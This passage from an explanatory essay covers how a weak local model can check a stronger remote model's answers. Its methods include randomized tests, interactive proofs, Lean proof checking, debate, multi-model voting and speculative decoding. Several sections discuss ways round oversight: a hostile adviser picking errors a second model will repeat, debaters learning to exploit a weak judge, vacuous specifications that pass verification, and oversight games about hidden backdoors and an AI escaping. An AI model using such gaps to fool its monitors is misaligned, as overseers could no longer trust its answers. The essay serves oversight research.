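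The plan doesn't prove that seven battens are too few. If the pieces add up to 29.5 metres, the proof is easy, because seven battens total only 28 metres. If they add up to 27 metres, seven battens may or may not be enough, and a proof that they aren't could be long. A remote model could therefore send a plan that uses more battens than necessary and still passes the check.

### Freivalds' test

Some answers can be checked without a certificate. Suppose the remote model is asked to multiply two large n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C. Freivalds' test checks whether C = AB without computing AB.

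1. Toss a coin for each of the n entries of a vector r, making each entry 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. In row i, the two results differ by d times the j-th entry of r, plus terms that don't depend on that entry. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of the j-th entry makes this difference zero. A wrong C therefore passes with a probability of at most one half.

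For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the remote side returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), they give (22, 50) and (22, 51), and the mismatch exposes the error. Two of the four possible vectors expose it.

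After 20 rounds with fresh coin flips, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ (1 in 1,048,576) chance of passing. For n = 10,000, the amounts of computation required are as follows.

| Task | Multiplications | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the product by the schoolbook method | 10¹² | About 10¹² |
| One round of the test | 10⁸ | At most 3 × 10⁸ |
| Twenty rounds | 2 × 10⁹ | At most 6 × 10⁹ |

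Checking the product therefore takes 500 times fewer multiplications than finding it with the schoolbook method. In theory, the gap is now much smaller. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, meaning that it needs about n^2.25 operations, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. In November OpenAI released a proof, formalised in the proof language Lean, that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the best exponent known in 2024 as about 2.371. One round of the test needs about n² operations. At this size, ignoring constant factors, finding the product with the schoolbook method takes n times as many operations as one round of checking. The ratio falls to about 30 at the 2024 exponent and 10 at the new one, so 20 rounds could take more operations than the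 multiplication itself.

If no method can beat an exponent of 9/4, the gap between the computation needed to find an answer and to check it can't close. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, in which case finding would have taken hardly more computation than checking. Maier adds that the result concerns how computation grows for very large matrices and would not change practical computing, so the 500-fold saving over the schoolbook method still applies.

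The error bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one that an adversary designs, provided that the local side chooses each random r after it receives C. If the remote model knew r in advance, it could easily build a wrong C that passes. Even if the remote model sends 1,000 wrong products in a row, the chance that any of them passes is below 0.1%, and ten more rounds per product bring it back below one in a million. The test assumes exact arithmetic. If both sides round their decimals, even honest results differ slightly, so the local side must allow a tolerance, and some small errors will then get through.

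### Interactive proofs

Sometimes the weaker party has to ask questions. Suppose a paint expert tells the firm's owner that two lacquers differ in colour, although they look identical to her. She paints one card with each and writes the names on the backs. Then, 20 times, she tosses a coin to choose a card and shows the expert only the front. He can name the right lacquer every time if the two differ, but if they are identical he has to guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses is again 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty correct answers therefore give her strong evidence of a difference she can't see. But a scratch on the front of one card would let the expert pass even with identical lacquers, so the evidence depends on the fronts having no other difference he could notice.

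In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong prover it doesn't trust. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines such a proof by two error rates, c and s.

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with probability greater than s, whatever it does.

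Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test never reject a correct matrix product (c = 0) and accept a wrong one with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576 (s). Soundness holds whatever the prover does, so only the verifier and its random numbers have to be trusted. Completeness requires a prover that is able and willing to answer. A remote model can always fail on purpose, and the local side then has to abstain or use its fallback.

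In 1992 Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). The prover in that theorem may need an impractical amount of time. Later protocols for delegating computation let the prover run in polynomial time and the verifier in much less. Related protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that such protocols are already widely used.

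With this kind of protocol, the firm could rent a server to run its cutting-plan software and receive a proof that the server ran that exact program and list of pieces. The proof would not show that the program makes good plans.

These results need a computation with a precise mathematical definition. Many tasks also depend on human judgment or on facts from the web, and no interactive proof with a single prover can cover every computation of that kind. Chen and colleagues show that a single untrusted prover is still enough if the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the judgments were wrong. (Their protocols are an alternative to debate, in which two models argue before a judge.)

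A simplified case shows why robustness helps. Suppose the remote model labels 10,000 old letters as coming from satisfied or dissatisfied customers. It labels 5,800 as satisfied and concludes that most customers were satisfied. If that conclusion is false, at least 800 labels, or 8%, must be wrong. After receiving all the labels, the owner picks 56 letters at random and reads them. If 8% or more of the labels are wrong, the chance that all 56 letters have the right label is below 1%.

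The drawback is poor completeness, since an honest model with 2% of its labels wrong would pass only about a third of the time. In practice she would read more letters and tolerate a few errors. The method also fails if the result depends on a single letter. For example, if the remote model reports that no customer threatened to sue but one did, she will almost certainly miss that letter by reading 56 at random.

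Self-proving models apply interactive proofs to machine learning by training a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as standard soundness with a relaxed form of completeness that holds on average over a distribution of inputs. The model may therefore fail to prove some correct answers, but the bound on accepting wrong ones covers every input. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that somebody has to design the verifier, which limits self-proving models to tasks with a known exact check. No such check is known for the staircase's tax treatment.

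### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules of logic and rejects any proof with an invalid step, which requires no mathematical insight. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs suits language models because a hallucinated proof does no harm if the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

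One example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that by the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified the proof as correct based on four findings.

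1. The statement was right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proved that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement and drew only on Mathlib.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. They worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

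Nobody had to understand the proof to check it. The statement is two lines long, though it relies on Mathlib's definitions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes and that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. That run needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped workstation could provide.

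Checking a proof can require a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory on an ordinary machine. The proof did compile on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If a remote model sends a proof too large for the firm to check, the firm should treat the answer as unproved.

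The firm has to trust the checker, and checkers have had bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug without being asked to, but responded by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The firm can likewise run two or three independent checkers, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them.

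Programs can have machine-checked proofs too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. The project turned these tests into statements about all inputs up to a set size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

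This is a much stronger guarantee than testing gives, but it covers only whether the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. A library that parses €100 as €1,000 could still satisfy it.

### The gap between specification and intention

A proof checker can confirm that a program satisfies its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do, but not that the specification captures what the user wanted. Xena gives an example from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A version for Lean's natural numbers looks right but is false, because they include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

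Now suppose the firm asks the remote model for a script that pays suppliers. The model returns the script, a specification, and a proof that the script satisfies the specification. The proof is valid, and the local checker accepts it. The first row of the table shows a specification the remote model might have written, and each later row adds a rule to those above it.

| Specification | A script that satisfies it |
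|---|---|
| Every payment is positive, and the total never exceeds the balance | Sends the whole balance to a stranger |
| Every payment also matches an approved invoice in amount and account number | Pays the same invoice every day |
| The script also pays no invoice twice | Pays nothing |
| The script also pays every approved invoice by its due date if the balance allows | Pays for oak that arrived split, because the owner approved the invoice before delivery |

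This can happen even when the remote model isn't hostile. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for writing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 and the Dafny verifier. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification. A postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, so the 1.9% figure probably understates how many programs had a meaningful one. But when a program has no postcondition, Dafny's acceptance doesn't prove that its result is right.

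Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always makes the reference. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though faulty tests or tools could have caused some failures.

Mistakes in the code can also end up in the specification. For *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong, and asked language models to write specifications from both the requirement and the code. Some wrong programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the bug, and others because the specification described what the faulty code did. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem.

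The local side should write the specification, or at least review it, before it sees any code. This works quite well for payments because the rules are few, the owner knows them, and several already exist in the firm's gate. The remote model can still propose a specification, as long as the firm keeps its own approved copy and a program confirms that the proof is about exactly that copy. The Lean community did the same when it isolated the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

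The review has to include the assumptions. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a routine for swapping upper and lower case whose specification passed verification although it excluded valid inputs such as "+". Similarly, a payment script could come with a proof that holds only if the invoice list contains no duplicates, although the firm needs the proof more when there are duplicates.

A formal specification may be too hard for both a weak local model and the owner to read, but the owner can test it on examples. She lists a dozen payments that must never happen, such as a second payment of the same invoice or a payment to an old account, and a program checks that the specification rules out each one. She also lists a few ordinary payments that it must allow, and cases it must rule out because the script wrongly pays nothing, such as an approved invoice left unpaid on its due date with enough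 money in the account. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), earlier research found that running specifications on examples catches errors that a model acting as judge misses. The examples would expose the errors in the first three specifications in the table, but would expose the error in the fourth only if she thought of the split oak.

Some specifications are too large to review with confidence. Xena reports that the machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and that nobody was yet known to have checked all the important ones by hand. A specification for the staircase's tax treatment would have to formalise the relevant tax law, and the firm would need an expert to tell whether the remote model had done that correctly.

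### Sorting the subtasks

Before the firm delegates a subtask, it can ask what its own side will be able to establish about the answer.

| Class | Examples | What the local side can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly checkable | A cutting plan that needs at most eight battens; a payment script with a proof for the firm's own specification | The answer has the stated property, apart from any small error chance that the local side has set itself |
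| Testable | A repaired invoice script, tried on last year's invoices; labels on 10,000 letters | How the answer does on the cases tried, and sometimes a bound on the error rate |
| Neither | The tax treatment of the staircase; whether a letter misleads the client | Little or nothing before the firm has to act |

How an answer can be checked depends on the exact claim. If the remote model finds a letter in which a customer threatens to sue, that letter is a certificate the weak model can check. If it reports that there is no such letter, the firm can only check by sampling the letters or reading them all.

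The firm can often check part of a task exactly even when it can't check the whole. It may be unable to prove the invoice script correct, but a separate program can recompute every total from the price list, apply the discount once, and compare the bank account number with the firm's own. The firm can then block every invoice with a wrong total or account number, even if the script is full of bugs.

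Less of the tax question can be checked this way. If the remote model quotes a provision, a program can confirm that the words appear in the official text. It can also check the arithmetic on the invoice. Deciding whether the provision covers a staircase that the firm's own joiners install in the customer's house still takes judgment.

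## Judging advice that comes without a proof

No program can confirm the remote model's answer about the staircase, a plan for fitting it in three days, or a diagnosis of why the lacquer on the last one blistered. The local model can only read such advice and judge whether it seems right. Trusted monitoring, a line of research in AI control, depends on the same ability, because a weaker, trusted model reads a stronger model's output.

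### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

The local model can make two errors here. It over-follows when it acts on bad advice, and it under-follows when it rejects good advice.

Suppose the firm asks 100 questions with two possible answers, such as whether to charge tax, and the remote model gets 90 right. A local model that always follows the advice also gets 90 right. A more critical local model rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers but also 18 of the 90 right ones, and gives the opposite answer each time. It gets 72 + 6 = 78 right, fewer than the model that always follows the advice, even though it rejects most of the bad advice.

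Suppose a critical model answers correctly 80% of the time when its adviser is right and 60% of the time when its adviser is wrong. If the adviser is right with probability q, the critical model is right with probability 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q), which exceeds q only when q is below 0.75. A mediocre judge with a good adviser therefore does best to follow all the advice, and it will score higher for doing so on tests that use only good advisers. If the remote model turned hostile and gave only wrong answers, a model that always follows advice would get nothing right. The critical model would get 60% right if it still caught 60% of the wrong answers, but a hostile adviser would choose ones that are harder to catch.

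People face the same problem when they take advice from an AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers who study this separate four outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding wrong advice and overriding right advice. Accuracy alone can't replace these four, because it can rise either when people judge advice better or when they follow it more often.

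### Directions to a goal

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) gave language models directions on two five-by-five grid maps. Averaged across 42 model versions, the models reached the goal in 78.8% of episodes with helpful directions and 3.8% with misleading ones.

The 75-point gap between good and bad advice could come entirely from the good advice helping. If the model would rarely have found the goal alone, bad directions could hardly make it do worse. To separate help from harm, an experiment needs a control in which the model gets no advice. The benefit of good advice is then the improvement over the control, and the harm of bad advice is the drop below it.

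Satla and Nagaraj added this control in a second experiment, with three models and 96 maps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and reaching a decoy earned 0.7. The misleading directions led to the decoy, but a model that followed them to the end still had enough moves left to reach the goal. In some conditions, the model saw only its immediate surroundings and the places it had already visited. In others, it saw every connection and every reward, so it could work out where the goal was. Each figure in the table is the share of 192 episodes in which the model reached the goal.

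| Model | Surroundings only, no advice | Surroundings only, helpful | Surroundings only, misleading | Full map, no advice | Full map, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 19.8% | 93.2% | 11.5% | 70.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.1% | 100% | 19.8% | 79.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 99.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-4.1-mini's results show why the control with no directions matters. When the model saw only its surroundings, its success rate was 80 points higher with helpful directions than with misleading ones. But it did about as well with misleading directions as with none, so nearly all of the gap came from the helpful directions improving its performance.

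Misleading advice did more harm when the models had the full map. It lowered Command A's performance by 18.75 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 26.6) and GPT-4.1-mini's by 13.54 points (5.7 to 21.4). Both models had all the information they needed to reject the directions, and they used it fairly well without advice. A local model may therefore follow bad advice even when it has enough information to recognize that the advice is bad. Gemini's results with the full map are inconclusive because about 95% of those episodes ended when an answer hit the length limit.

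The harm also depended on how the bad advice began. On the 48 maps where the misleading route started differently from the helpful one, it lowered success by 44.8 points for Command A and 34.4 for GPT-4.1-mini. On the other 48, where both routes began with the same steps, misleading advice raised each model's success by 7.3 points. The two groups contain different maps, so the shared start may not be the cause. Still, a plan with a sound beginning could plausibly help a model that later notices where it is heading. The firm would have no similar way to notice that it had charged the wrong tax.

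A warning may not protect a weak model either. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated over a used car with a hidden defect, and weaker buyers often accepted bad deals even after a monitor warned them that the seller was concealing something.

### One adviser or two opposed ones

A second strong model that argues against the first could point out flaws that the local model would miss. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two strong models argue for opposing answers before the judge. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

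Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate also did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. Part of the benefit Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters passing on evidence rather than from judges assessing arguments better. The firm could use this by requiring two debaters to quote the tax law, since a program can check each quotation.

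Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison fairer to consultancy by not forcing any model to defend an answer. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the same model acted as critic and decided for itself whether to agree. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

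The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge, when its verdict was correct, had worked through the problem itself rather than summarised what it was told.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
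| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The exception was Opus 4.5, which had been rejecting too many right solutions and improved mostly by accepting more of them. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. Five pairings are too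 few to establish a rule, but the failures involved the two smallest judges of known size, which are also the easiest to run on an office workstation.

The judge did as well with only the solution and the critic's opening statement as with the full debate, so later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant still worked less well than debate. The firm would gain more by asking a second model "What is wrong with this answer?" than by asking it to argue for an answer of its own.

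Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested material closer to advice: 100 pairs of competing claims about little-known technologies. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, so one debater always defended a falsehood. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single consultant. The starting figures were low because the study deliberately included many people who began with false beliefs. Even after a debate, people scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

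Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. All three small open models got worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a firm that used it as a judge would have done better not to show it the debates.

Training advisers to win debates has risks too. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

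### What happens as the gap widens

A local model that can judge today's remote model may not be able to judge next year's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight depends on the difference in ability. They had pairs of models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent that wants to get past it. From the results, they gave every model one rating as a guard and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

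probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A guard whose rating in the game is 400 points below its opponent's wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues related these ratings to a measure of general ability and estimated how often the guard succeeds when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

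| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which the guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps with a 90% success rate each works only 66% of the time. In all four games, success generally falls further as the gap grows.

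These percentages are rough estimates because they come from lines fitted to simple games. The firm may learn more from how the ratings changed with ability. In debate, judges did better as they became more capable, but debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponent more than the guard. A better local model might therefore help the firm more with assessing arguments about tax than with finding a deliberate flaw in the invoice script.

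### The argument for a second opinion

The firm could also ask a second company's model the same tax question and follow the advice if the two models agree. The argument for doing this has three premises.

1. The second model can often tell when the first model's answer is wrong.
2. The two models make their mistakes independently.
3. The local side knows what to do when the models disagree.
4. So advice that both models endorse is safe to follow.

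The premise about competence is reasonable if the firm asks another strong remote model, but much weaker if it asks a second small model, since Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from a critic that was no better than the judge.

Independence matters more than it may seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. The same arithmetic works for any two kinds of error:

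chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of questions and the other on 10%. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both are wrong on 0.5%. If the second model repeats every mistake of the first, both are wrong on 5%, and comparing their answers catches none of those mistakes. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for the written answers of 15 open models, both are wrong on 2.1%, about four times the rate for independent errors.

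Some correlations are much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by three leading companies' models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Legal questions are the nearest published case to the staircase, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got one wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Better models don't solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models than between inaccurate ones.

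For the firm, a second model's accuracy matters more than who built it. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models from different families make different errors, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

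Both models can also make the same mistake because the question contains a false statement. If the assistant tells them that the customer will install the staircase, when the firm's joiners will, both may reason correctly and still give the same wrong answer.

### Asking more models

Adding more opinions helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

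k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But the legal benchmark has the same pattern. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

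Chen (2026) points out a limit on all such methods in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* If every model is wrong on a question, no vote among their answers can be right. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models Chen tested failed on the same 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The limit can be tighter for open-ended questions. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7%.

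Correlations between the errors of pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no pair's errors are correlated. It could be that on every question either none or exactly two of them are wrong, so they never all fail together. With the same pairwise correlations, it could instead be that on every question either exactly one or all three are wrong, in which case they all fail together on a quarter of the questions.

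Groups of models that discuss a question can do worse than groups that vote separately. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 53.8% for the minority and 5.1% for the majority, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion between different models may therefore be useful even though they share many mistakes.

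### Combining many weak verifiers

A more careful way of combining opinions has worked much better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) presents Weaver, which selects one answer from many as follows.

1. A language model writes 100 answers to the same question.
2. Up to 33 weak verifiers, which are other language models and scoring models, rate each answer. Weaver turns the ratings into yes-or-no votes and discards poor verifiers.
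3. It estimates the accuracy of each remaining verifier from how often the verifiers agree, using known answers for only about 1% of the questions.
4. It gives more weight to accurate verifiers and picks the answer that is most likely to be right.

Weaver chose the right answer 87.7% of the time on average across four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The most common answer was right 72.2% of the time, and the answer chosen by an unweighted average of ten highly ranked scoring models was right 69.1% of the time. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. With models of eight billion parameters or fewer, which a workstation can run, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for the most common answer.

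These gains seem to contradict Kohli, who found that weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Two differences probably explain much of the discrepancy. Kohli's nine judges were about equally accurate, so weighting them could not help much, whereas the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weaver also chooses among 100 answers, so it only has to rank one right answer first, while Kohli's judges had to decide every item.

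Weaver also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, given whether an answer is correct. If several verifiers share a bias, their agreement can make all of them look accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that each added verifier contributes less, and attribute this to shared biases on hard questions. They tested Weaver on answers from a model that was not hostile, but a hostile remote model could send 100 versions of the same wrong answer, leaving no correct one to pick.

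### What to do when the models disagree

When the two models disagree, the firm can ask the accountant, which a local model alone cannot do. Suppose the firm puts 1,000 yes-or-no tax questions to both models, which have error rates of 5% and 10% and an error correlation of 0.25. The better model alone would get 50 wrong. Both models would be wrong on 21 questions, and they would disagree on 108, which go to the accountant. If she answers all of those correctly, 21 errors remain, compared with 5 if the models' errors were independent.

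The second opinion more than halves the number of wrong answers but requires 108 calls to the accountant. About 1 in 42 of the answers that both models agree on is still wrong. In practice, disagreement between the models may reveal a smaller share of mistakes than in this example. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on internal activity, it exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate reader's mistakes.

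The firm can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving each model a claim and its opposite in separate queries, such as "This sale is taxable here" and "This sale is not taxable here". If both models accept both claims, each has accepted a false one. The check misses any case where both models accept only the false claim, and more consistent models make a larger share of their mistakes this way.

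Agreement can also make people less careful. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI system. People followed the system's advice more often when the display showed that its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. But the researchers had arranged the cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. If the assistant displays "two models confirm this", the owner may check less, even though the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

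These figures describe mistakes that nobody planned. A hostile adviser could choose an error common among language models, so that the second model is likely to repeat it. The measured correlations don't limit how often that would work. The accountant is a better check because she can consult the law, look at the contract and ask who will install the staircase. But she adds much less if she types the question into the same remote model.

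## Speculative decoding and which model has the last word

So far, the local model has judged advice only after the remote model finished writing it. Speculative decoding instead compares the two models at each token as the text is written. A theorem guarantees that the output exactly follows the probabilities of the model that accepts or rejects tokens, however bad the other model is. The joinery firm would need its local model in that role, but in normal use the strong model has it.

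### The algorithm

A large language model spends much of its time loading its parameters from memory, so it can score several tokens in about the time it needs to write one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, 2022) and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, 2023) independently used this to speed up a large model, called the target, with a small draft model.

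1. The draft model writes a few tokens and records the probabilities from which it drew each one.
2. The target reads them all in a single run and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. Working from left to right, the system accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, target probability / draft probability).
4. At the first rejection, it redraws that token from the leftover distribution and discards the rest of the draft.
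5. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the target.

To find the leftover distribution, the system subtracts the draft model's probability from the target's for every possible token, sets negative results to zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. This leaves only the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely.

Suppose the draft is "The sale is exempt from". The system accepts "The sale is", rejects "exempt" and samples "taxable" instead. It also drops "from", which the draft model had written to follow "exempt".

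If the system accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8 and the draft model proposes five at a time, each run of the target model yields 3.7 tokens on average. Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of 2.3 to 3.4 times for an 11-billion-parameter target model with a 77-million-parameter draft model.

### Why the output follows the target exactly

For any token x, let d(x) be the draft model's probability and t(x) the target's. The token can reach the output in two ways.

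The draft model may propose x and the system may accept it. The probability of this is

d(x) × min(1, t(x)/d(x)) = min(d(x), t(x))

Otherwise, the system may reject the drafted token and redraw x. The chance R of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of min(d, t) over all tokens. Before scaling, the leftover amount for x is t(x) − min(d(x), t(x)). Because the target's probabilities add up to 1, these amounts add up to R as well, so scaling them means dividing by R. The probability of a rejection followed by x is therefore

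R × (t(x) − min(d(x), t(x))) / R = t(x) − min(d(x), t(x))

The two probabilities add up to t(x), and the draft model's probabilities cancel out. The same argument applies at the next position, given the text so far. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that every complete text has exactly the probability that the target model alone would give it.

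Suppose someone asks the firm's assistant to write a fake safety certificate for a staircase, and the first token determines whether it complies or refuses. The draft model complies with probability 0.6 and the target model with probability 0.1.

The system accepts a drafted "comply" with probability 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, so a drafted "comply" reaches the output with probability 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. The system always accepts a drafted "refuse", and after a rejection it can only redraw "refuse". The pair therefore complies with probability 0.1, the same as the target alone.

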